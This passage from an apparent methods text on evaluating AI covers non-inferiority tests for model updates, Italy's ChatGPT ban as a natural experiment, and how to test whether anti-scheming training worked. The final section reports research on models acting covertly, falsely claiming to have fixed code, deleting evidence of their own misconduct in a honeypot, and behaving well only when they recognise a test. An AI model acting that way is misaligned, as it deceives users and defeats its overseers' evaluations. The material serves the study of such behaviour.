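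The program has also changed. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the main result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It did no better on the 200 interval cancers, giving the highest score to 89 of them, compared with 90 for version 1.7. It raised 23 interval cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 others from it, so the two versions would send different women for a second reading.

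Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This is much cheaper than another trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and their decisions were part of what MASAI tested.

### The same test for a model update

A developer could use MASAI's design to show that an updated chatbot is no less safe than its predecessor. Suppose the old model gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations, and the developer will accept at most 20% more, or 1.2%. If the two models are in fact equally safe, the number of conversations needed for each is

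n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 38,900

If harm occurred in 0.1% of conversations, each model would need about 390,000. Halving the margin would quadruple either figure.

Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. If both models give harmful replies to the same 0.6% of prompts, and each also gives harmful replies to a different 0.4%, the variance of the paired difference is about 0.008 instead of 0.0198, and about 15,700 prompts are enough. The result then applies to those kinds of prompts, but not necessarily to live conversations.

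Comparing two versions of some systems requires human labels only where the versions disagree. If two versions of a safety filter give the same verdict on 99.9% of messages, their error rates cannot differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever the correct verdicts are. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) used this bound to certify 56% of harmless updates without any human labels. The method does not work for open-ended chat, where two models rarely write the same reply and someone has to judge both.

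Grading errors can bias the test towards "no worse", as careless conduct can in a clinical trial. The AI grader in the benchmark example turned a 1% harm rate into a reported 2.9%. With that grader, a test with a 20% margin on the reported rates would accept a true increase in the harm rate of about 65%.

Many launch rules instead release an update unless a test finds significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare the two approaches. Suppose an update lowers a score by 20 points when the developer would accept a fall of 5, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. The rule that looks for significant harm would release the update 56% of the time, and a non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time. The paper also simulated updates that had to be acceptable for each of 32 groups, such as different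 languages. Requiring every group to pass needs no correction for multiple tests, because each extra requirement makes a release harder. But it reduces power, and in the paper's experiments on real data, the non-inferiority test rejected every update for lack of evidence. A developer who adopts this approach should expect to keep the old model more often or run much larger tests.

Testing each version for non-inferiority against the previous one also does not prevent slow drift, which medical researchers call biocreep and which ChatGPT's A/B tests could have missed. If five updates in a row each raised harm by just under 20%, all of them would be within the margin, but the last would be nearly 2.5 times as harmful as the original model.

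## Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment

The MASAI trial could randomly assign women to have their mammograms read with AI support, but researchers can't randomly block ChatGPT for half of Europe to measure its effect on programmers. Italy's temporary block in spring 2023 offers a natural experiment instead. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the authority's objections included the lack of a legal basis for training models on personal data and the lack of any way to check users' ages.

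The ban was a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group of people and leaves a similar group alone, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The Garante's complaints had nothing to do with how much code Italians were writing. Three papers used the ban to measure ChatGPT's effect on programmers, but their results differed: a halving of software releases, no overall change, and a 6.4% fall in output.

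### Difference-in-differences

Comparing Italy before and during the ban would mix up its effect with everything else that changed that month, including Easter. Comparing Italy with France during the ban would mix it up with lasting differences between the two countries. Difference-in-differences combines the comparisons. Here is an invented example with the share of programmers who save any code on a working day:

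| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30% | 27% | −3 points |
| France | 34% | 33% | −1 point |
| Italy minus France | −4 points | −6 points | −2 points |

France's change stands in for what would have happened in Italy anyway. Without the ban, Italy would have gone from 30% to 29%, so the estimated effect is 27% − 29%, or −2 points. It doesn't matter that the French programmers were more active to begin with, because the method subtracts any fixed difference. It does matter that the two countries would have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends:

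estimate = true effect + (Italy's change without the ban − France's change)

If more Italians than French people take Easter week off, and Italy would have fallen by 2 points even without the ban, the true effect is only −1. The bracketed term depends on what would have happened in Italy without the ban, so we cannot show from data that it is zero.

### Three estimates of the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. According to the abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

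The 50% refers to releases, which are packaged versions of a program for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4%. With about 960 such users in Italy, that is roughly 23 fewer cases of someone publishing a release over the two days. The 95% interval for the fall is about 0.2 to 2.2 points, or 9% to 91% of the base. Users without an organisation showed no significant effect, and neither group changed significantly on three broader measures of activity. The fall in releases was therefore the only significant result in eight tests, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

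A fall of 50% is also implausibly large. If a fifth of these developers had used ChatGPT and all of them had stopped releasing software, releases would have fallen by about 20%. For releases to halve, ChatGPT users would need to have produced at least half of them, four months after the chatbot's launch.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It studied 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. The main outcome was whether a user did any of several kinds of work on a given day, such as saving code or closing a reported problem. Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on this outcome (+0.6 percentage points on a base of 23%, with an interval from −0.9 to +2.1).

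Users who joined GitHub in 2017 or later were 1.9 percentage points more likely to do some work, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users closed fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been holding back beginners, who find them hard to spot. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the earlier result, which has since been replaced, as showing a significant drop in coding productivity.

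Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
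| Outcome | Any release that day | Any coding output that day | Weekly count of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes |
| All users | Releases down 50%, only for users with an organisation | No significant effect | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No significant effect on releases (newer accounts, users with an organisation) | Up 8% | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effects of losing ChatGPT, because software takes weeks to write and test. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show a 7.9% fall in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

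The outcome measures differ too. A weekly count gives most weight to a few very active people (the Italian average was 5.9 actions a week, with a standard deviation of 17), while a yes-or-no measure weights everyone equally. The definition of a beginner also changed, from the newer half of accounts to the newest quarter. Running each team's analysis on the other's data would show which of these choices matters most.

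The 2024 paper's finding of no overall effect depends on including separate linear trends for Italy and the other countries over the eight days, as its main analysis does. Without those trends, the ban appears to have raised output across all users by 1.2 points, a significant result. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their estimates as stable when they remove the trends, which is true for beginners but not for all users combined.

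### Looking for trends before the ban

If Italy and the comparison countries followed parallel trends before the ban, it is more plausible that they would have stayed parallel without it. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar French and Portuguese users, then estimated the gap between the groups in each of the eight weeks before the ban, relative to the last of those weeks. None of the gaps was significant, which they take as support for parallel trends.

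The estimates nevertheless drift downward before the ban. Relative to the other countries, Italian output was about 6% higher in the first two of those weeks and about 1% lower in the second and third weeks before the ban. A straight line through all eight weeks, extended into April, predicts a fall of about 6% during the ban, which is almost the entire estimated effect. The line is uncertain because each weekly figure could be off by 7 to 9 percentage points. Output also recovered after access returned, which a continuing decline would not explain. The data are consistent with both the full estimated effect and a much smaller one.

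Roth, an economist who studies these designs, calls testing for earlier trends a very natural check but warns that it has several limitations. A major one is low power, which means the test can easily miss a trend as large as the effect itself.

### Placebo dates

Another check is to rerun the analysis with a false date for the ban. If it still finds an effect, something other than the ban is producing it. Kreitmeir and Raschky did this for the week before Easter 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and report that the results were statistically insignificant.

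The size of the placebo results is less reassuring. Beginners' chance of doing some work rose by 1.6 percentage points in the placebo week, compared with 1.9 in the real one. The placebo result was statistically insignificant partly because the 2022 sample had fewer than half as many beginners. Easter may explain part of the similarity, since the days after the ban were also the week before Easter. Most Spanish regions have a public holiday on the Thursday, which would make Italians look busier by comparison. But Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the main analysis leaving out each comparison country in turn, including Spain, and got similar results.

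The other placebo test treated the ban as if it had started one week earlier. The strongest result for beginners had been in the share of their proposed changes that project owners accepted. In Italy, that share fell by 0.6 points in the week before the real ban and rose by 1.2 points after it, so up to half of the rise may have been a return to normal.

### People who got around the ban

Italians could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day of the ban. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% that week.

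Evasion dilutes the estimate, as patients who ignored the chatbot link did in the Sichuan trial. Suppose 40% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those got around the block. Then 30% of all developers lost access, and a 6.4% fall across all developers would mean a fall of about 21% among those who did. Bonabi and colleagues tested for dilution by analysing the first week alone, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and got similar results. But the search data suggest that interest in VPNs was highest that week.

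A block may also be ineffective for longer than a month. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) used a classifier to look for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in scientific preprints, and estimated that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. The comparison is confounded, because scientists in those countries may need more help with English, but the higher use is hard to explain if the blocks worked.

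Even if no one had evaded the ban, it would measure the effect of suddenly losing ChatGPT, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. The effect of regaining access is no easier to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues found that developers reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more after the ban than before it, and they attribute the increase to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT increases such work, the ban should have reduced it, but the estimated fall was only 2.8% and was not statistically significant.

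### One treated country

All three papers calculate standard errors as if users were independent, although the ban applied to one whole country. Any other event in Italy that month, such as a strike or a school holiday, could have affected many users at once. This is an extreme case of the clustering problem from the benchmark section, because the treated group is a single cluster.

Suppose local events make each country's monthly change in output vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The gap between Italy and the average of two other countries then has a standard deviation of 3 × √(1 + 1/2), or 3.7 points, however many users each country has. A 6.4% fall would be 1.7 standard deviations from zero, below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

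Researchers can instead run the same analysis on every country, as if each had been banned, and see how unusual Italy looks. By chance alone, Italy would have the most extreme result a third of the time with three countries and 4% of the time with 25. Kreitmeir and Raschky came closer to this for VPN searches and Tor, using data on 25 EU countries. They used a synthetic control method, which builds an artificial Italy from the other countries' data, and an error calculation designed for few treated units.

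*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a better comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. News about a company reaches both groups, so it can't explain the gap, though an Italian holiday still could.

### How far could the trends have diverged?

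Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, set a limit on how far trends could have departed from parallel, rather than asking whether they were parallel. One version assumes that, after the event, the departure from one period to the next is at most M times the largest one seen before it. The researcher then reports the range of effects for each value of M.

In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures, the largest week-to-week shift between Italy and the other countries before the ban was about 5%. Setting M = 1 assumes that a shift of up to that size, in either direction, could have happened in the first week without the ban. By a rough calculation, the estimated 7.9% fall for that week then becomes a range from about 3% to 12%. The shifts can add up, so the allowance grows to 10% by the second week, and that week's estimated 2.9% fall is too small to show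 whether the ban had a negative or positive effect.

Sampling error also weakens the first-week result. Its ordinary 95% interval ends at a fall of 1.4%, so a shift about 0.3 times as large as the earlier one would bring zero into the range. That multiple is the breakdown value of M. It serves the same purpose as an E-value but is measured against the study's own history. The full method, implemented in the HonestDiD software package, also allows for noise in the earlier shifts. A second version assumes that any existing drift continues and limits how sharply it can bend. On Bonabi and colleagues' figures, continuing the drift in a straight line already accounts for nearly all of the fall.

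### Staggered launches

Companies create similar natural experiments whenever they launch a feature in some places before others. Chowdhury, in *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, argues that researchers should use these launches because they happen anyway, involve real users and don't require anyone to withhold a feature. In Chowdhury's example, a social media platform lacks the computing power to introduce AI moderation everywhere at once. Evaluators record response times, rule violations, complaints and user satisfaction in all regions before and after the first launches, and compare the changes. Chowdhury considers the result strong directional evidence, though weaker than a trial's. The main danger is that a company launches first where problems are worst, since those regions might have improved anyway.

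Launching a feature at different dates in different regions can also bias a simple regression, because it uses regions that already have the feature as comparisons for later ones. Suppose a filter lowers the rate of harmful replies by 2 points in its first month and by a total of 3 in its second. Region A gets it in March and region B in April. In April, B's rate falls by 2 points and A's by another 1, so comparing B with A gives an effect of 1 point instead of 2.

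The remedy is to compare each region only with regions that don't yet have the feature. A study of Chinese pupils described by PPC Land similarly compared pupils who took up AI at different times with those who still hadn't by the end of the study. Around 80% had adopted it by then, so the comparison depended on the unusual minority who had not.

The main problem in a November 2026 working paper on small Chinese online sellers, by Panle Jia Barwick, Lu Fang and colleagues, is also that sellers chose whether to use AI. According to Market Business News, they matched sellers who used AI tools built into an e-commerce platform with similar sellers who did not, and compared the changes in their sales. Adopters' monthly sales rose by an estimated 51.6% and their orders by 47.0%. Matching can make the groups alike in past sales but not in their plans. A seller about to expand has more reason to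 try a tool that writes product descriptions, and would have grown without it.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments on an online retail platform that found sales gains of 0% to 16.3%. These results are a reason to doubt that the tools alone raised sales by half, but the gap between that figure and the experimental gains doesn't measure bias, because the experiments tested different uses of AI.

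### Records for studying a safety feature

ChatGPT returned to Italy with a safety feature that could have been studied this way. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, required OpenAI to show users in Italy a notice about their data and ask them to declare that they were adults. To learn whether the age check reduced children's exposure to unsuitable replies, a researcher would need the rate of such replies to children in Italy and in comparison countries for many weeks before and after the ban. Because the notice was introduced at the same time as the age check, the researcher could estimate only their combined effect.

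For a launch to be usable, a company has to start recording before it happens:

- the exact time the feature went live in each region, its version, and whether it was active in each conversation
- why some regions came first, and every other change made there at around the same time
- a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the feature, such as one fixed grader applied to random samples of conversations from all regions
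- signs of evasion, such as new accounts, VPN use or a false age, and the number of users who left

A filter's log of blocked replies starts on launch day, so it has no data from before then or from regions without the filter. Users who leave also matter, because if a strict filter drives away the people who make the riskiest requests, the harm rate among the remaining users will fall even if the filter blocks none of their requests.

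A company that controls the schedule can do better still by randomising the order of the regions. This takes little effort and turns the launch into a randomised trial, but the sample size is the number of regions.

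## Testing whether safety training reduced scheming

A developer that retrains a model can compare the old and new versions directly by giving them the same tests, whereas researchers studying Italy's ban had to estimate how Italian programmers would have behaved without it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a new kind of training had reduced covert behaviour in two models about thirtyfold. The training also made the models better at recognising tests. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so the reduction may not carry over to ordinary use.

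### The training and the tests

Scheming means covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply. Hidden goals can't be observed directly, so the study counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Covert actions are a surrogate metric for scheming because a model can take them without having a longer-term aim, for example by hiding a failed test run to look competent.

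Punishing covert actions in training could teach a model to hide them better. The researchers instead used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read a set of written rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and tell the model to share its reasoning with people and to refuse openly if it can't comply. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would also apply them in situations that training had not covered.

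Different researchers built the training and test environments, working independently. The more than 180 test environments were grouped into 26 evaluations. OpenAI also ran an internal test called Chat Deception. It is based on conversations representative of real use and checks for behaviour such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

| Test | Before training | After training | Relative fall |
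|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

OpenAI warns that Chat Deception uses a different method, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction there was smaller, but says awareness of being tested may be one factor. Another possibility is that claiming to have finished incomplete work is a habit that rules against scheming do less to change.

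The study also tested the easier version of the problem. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explained in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the researchers had not instructed or trained the models to resist the new training. A model already trying to preserve a hidden goal might respond differently.

### Two routes to the same result

Training could have lowered the rate of covert actions in two ways:

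training → behaviour

training → evaluation awareness → behaviour

Safety training can reduce covert actions in tests by making a model less inclined to act covertly, or by making it recognise more of the tests and behave well when it does. The two can produce identical test results. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Training could then halve its overall rate of covert action either by halving the rate in tests it doesn't recognise or by halving the share of tests it doesn't recognise.

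| | Tests recognised | Covert actions in unrecognised tests | Covert actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| After, if training changed the inclination | 20% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| After, if training only improved recognition | 97.5% | 15% | 0.4% |

In real use, where nothing resembles a test, the model in the second row would act covertly 0.5% of the time when it had the opportunity, and the model in the third row would do so 15% of the time.

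OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested rose after the anti-scheming training. It also rose after ordinary reinforcement learning meant to improve the models' abilities, so comparing a model before and after training can't show how much of the rise came from the anti-scheming rules. A control arm given an equal amount of unrelated training would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training in general.

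The problem has since affected decisions about released models. Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a later frontier model because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

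### What separating the routes requires

Mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Here the mediator is awareness. Suppose now that training raises the share of recognised tests from 20% to 70%, and also cuts covert actions in unrecognised tests from 15% to 3%. Combining each model with each level of awareness gives four rates:

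| | Awareness as before (20%) | Awareness as after (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 4.5% |
| Trained model | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The tests measured only the 12% and the 0.9%. The other two cells are counterfactuals, because they combine one version's inclinations with the other version's awareness. If a researcher changes the inclination first, the direct route accounts for 9.6 points of the fall and awareness for 1.5. If the awareness changes first, it accounts for 7.5 points and the direct route for 3.6. Awareness therefore explains 14% or 68% of the fall, depending on the order. Both figures are correct, and they differ because awareness makes more difference to a model that is more inclined to act covertly.

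To decide about release, the developer needs to know how often the trained model acts covertly when it does not suspect a test, which is a more useful estimand than either share. In this example that rate is 3%, more than three times the measured 0.9%.

Using only the test runs in which the model never mentions a test can bias the estimate of that figure, because a model may recognise a test without saying so and the remaining runs are not a fair sample. Far-fetched scenarios with an obvious temptation are easier to recognise as tests and perhaps more likely to provoke misconduct, so leaving out the recognised runs changes the mix of scenarios. Training can also create a confounder. If it teaches a model to reason for longer, the extra reasoning may improve both its recognition of tests and its judgement about right and wrong. Separating the effect of test awareness from the other effects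 of training therefore requires an intervention that changes awareness and nothing else that affects behaviour.

### Editing the stated reasoning

The models in the study write out a chain of thought, which is their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI and Apollo edited it. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted it. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is evidence that what a model writes about being tested affects what it does next. OpenAI's account gives only the direction of these effects, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% came from awareness of being tested.

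Such edits may also understate the effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that models often ignore or quickly overwrite sentences that someone else inserts into their reasoning. Sentences that the model wrote itself when its reasoning was resampled redirected the reasoning more effectively. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions, which suggests that who wrote a sentence mattered more than where it appeared.

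A more basic limitation is that removing a model's statements that it is being tested may not remove the awareness behind them. Heidari and colleagues measured both stated and internal awareness in six open models. In every model, a probe (a simple classifier that reads internal activations) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. A second AI model judged whether the answers showed signs of awareness and found none in at least 93.9% of them. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations.

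That correlation is weak partly because few answers show any awareness of being tested. If only about 5% do, the rank correlation that Heidari and colleagues used could not exceed about 0.39, even if those answers came from exactly the prompts with the highest probe scores. The result still gives little reason to assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention it.

### Altering internal representations

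Researchers can also try to change a model's evaluation awareness by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, as Kirk and colleagues did to vary a chatbot's warmth. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments with 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were features, patterns in the activations that a separate analysis had linked to concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic computed the other four as differences between the activations for opposite prompts, such as one saying that the scenario is real and one saying that it is fictional. It then suppressed each direction while running the model through scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

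| Test | Runs with stated awareness, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

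In one honeypot, a scenario designed as a trap, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Normally it refused, without mentioning that it might be in a test. With one direction in its activations suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

As its main control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength as the other features. This reduced stated awareness by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so a general disturbance of the model is an unlikely explanation. However, Anthropic did not standardise the strength of the four directions computed from prompts, one of which produced the file deletion. It also chose steering strengths to maximise visible effects and excluded garbled transcripts. If a direction garbles responses to some kinds of prompt more than others, the remaining prompts are not representative.

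The numbers are also small. If eight of the 100 prompts changed from good behaviour to bad and none changed back, McNemar's test gives a P-value of 0.008, which is above the 0.0036 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for 14 directions. The evidence that suppression matters comes from the whole pattern of results, including several directions with smaller effects, and the estimate for any single direction is uncertain.

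Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing evaluation awareness raised the rate of misaligned actions more in the snapshot than in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in ways independent of it. This conclusion assumes that steering suppressed awareness equally well in both versions, which is hard to check.

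Anthropic also acknowledged that its directions might combine awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing awareness would directly weaken ethical behaviour. It thought this unlikely because the prompts used to find the directions did not mention good or bad conduct. Random features can't test for this problem because they are unlikely to affect awareness or ethical behaviour.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied stated awareness of being tested in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and the rest of the model's reasoning, and fixed them at their average level. Across the models they studied, fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that stated this awareness from 12.6–51.8%, depending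 on the model, to at most 1.4%. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it never mentioned a test either with or without the intervention. On those questions, fixing 30,000 of the neurons lowered its refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the intervention that fixed the same neurons but left their contribution along that direction unchanged. The fall in refusals then splits into two parts:

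total fall = (unaltered − refusal part kept) + (refusal part kept − fully fixed)

Each term is the refusal rate under that condition. The second bracket, the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, made up 48% to 57% of the fall in refusals. Responses in which the unaltered model had mentioned a test accounted for 4% to 10%, with intervals that included zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness, because other internal changes may have contributed.

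This shows that bundling can be large, though only in one model and for refusals rather than covert actions. If recognising a test consists partly of these neurons becoming active, and their activity pushes the model towards refusal, then some of the "direct" half is also awareness affecting behaviour. We can't tell from this experiment whether the neurons carry two separate signals or one signal with two effects.

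The question is no easier to answer for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models show significant rates of evaluation awareness, which they do not always state. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness much more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against awareness made that model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

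Evaluation awareness may not always improve behaviour, either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering an open OpenAI model with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. A model that tries to please its testers might misbehave if the scenario seems to call for it. In that case, removing awareness would make the model look safer.

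Evaluation awareness may also be several different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so reducing the total amount of awareness is an unreliable goal. An experiment that suppresses one kind of awareness may leave in place the kind that affects the behaviour being tested.

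### What else an edit changes

The easiest way to change evaluation awareness is to edit the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose tendency to output a particular marker depended on whether the prompt looked like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment, which a researcher might treat as the same intervention, had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed system can also be under evaluation.

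*Compared to What?* (2026) explains that every change to a prompt is a compound treatment, because new words alter tone and associations as well as what the experimenter meant to change. Steering has side effects too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that, on two models, none of the steering methods it tested had a stronger intended effect than ordinary prompting without also having greater side effects.

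*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in a different setting, simulated experiments in which language models play the users. A researcher describes a user by age and sex, then has the model play that user in conversations with two versions of a chatbot. The model fills in whatever the description leaves out, partly based on the conversation, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks. If one health coach talks technically about training, the model may play a serious athlete, while a vaguer coach may get a less active user. The difference in satisfaction then reflects both the chatbots' quality and the users' characters. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such simulations as observational studies by default.

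Their test for this drift uses negative control outcomes, which the intervention should not be able to change but which would change if the hidden user did. They asked the simulated users about their race, citizenship and politics, putting each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answers could not influence one another. The distance between the answers in the two arms is

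TVD = ½ × Σ |P(answer in arm 1) − P(answer in arm 0)|

where TVD stands for total variation distance. Suppose that after talking to a chatbot that praises a book, 40% of simulated users call themselves Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% neither. After a chatbot that criticises it, the figures are 55%, 25% and 20%. The distance is half of 15 + 15 + 0, or 15 points. A chat about a book would hardly change a real person's party, so most of that gap would be drift.

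Lin and colleagues ran this check on models from several developers, usually with 100 simulated users and 30 trials each, and found substantial drift in many of them. Adding details to the user's description often reduced the drift. Details related to the experiment's topic tended to help, while general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse.

The distance can't fall below zero, so chance alone makes it positive on average. With 30 answers per arm and a yes-or-no question that splits evenly, it would average about 10 percentage points even with no drift. A poorly chosen control can also miss drift that affects the outcome.

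The same check would suit experiments on evaluation awareness, although Lin and colleagues did not study them. After steering a model or telling it that a scenario is real, a researcher could ask it, in separate branches, what its task is, whom the deleted files would have harmed and whether deleting them is wrong. If its answers are now less critical of the deletion, the intervention has changed more than awareness. Asking whether anyone will read its answers would be a bad control question, because a change in awareness ought to change the reply. Feng and colleagues ran one check of this kind and found that their intervention did not change accuracy on tests of general ability.

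### A training run is one observation

Thousands of answers from one trained model measure that model precisely, but they provide much less evidence about the training method, because training again with a different random order of examples might produce a model that behaves differently. In a test of the training method, the unit of randomisation is the training run, and the answers from one run form a cluster, like benchmark questions about the same passage.

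With R runs per arm and m answers from each trained model, the standard error of the difference between two training methods is

√(2 × (s_run² + s_answer²/m) / R)

where s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_answer the standard deviation of single answers. Suppose the rate of covert actions varies by 3 points between runs. With one run per arm, the standard error is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, however many answers the developer collects. At a covert-action rate of 10%, having 5,000 answers per model instead of an unlimited number adds less than 0.1 point to it. Five runs per arm reduce it to 1.9 points. The minimum detectable effect is then about 5 points by the usual formula, or about 6 once the developer has to estimate the variation from only ten runs. With a single run per arm there is no way to estimate the variation at all.

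Variation of this size would not explain OpenAI's main result. The fall for o3 was 12.6 points, three times the standard error for one run per arm, and o4-mini showed a similar relative fall. Smaller differences are less certain. Heidari and colleagues found that the share of answers showing at least weak signs of awareness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% between the last two training stages of Olmo3-32B, an open model. With 3,000 answers per stage, that rise is about four standard errors if the answers are independent. This is good evidence that these two versions differ, but weak evidence that the last stage of training generally raises awareness. In the smaller Olmo3-7B, the share rose only from 2.5% to 3.2%.

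A test suite can also have too few scenarios. Anthropic chose not to report full results from one misalignment suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on a blog. The model often said that it was in a test, and the suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios. If a model recognises one variant as a test, it will probably recognise the others, so hundreds of prompts may provide little more evidence than three.

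Repeating the whole training of a frontier model five times would be extremely expensive. Repeating only the anti-scheming stage from the same starting model costs far less, but it shows only how the method works on that starting model. A developer deciding whether to release one particular model does not need repeated training runs, because users will get only that model. The number of answers and the realism of the tests matter more.

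## Judging a new policy from logged conversations

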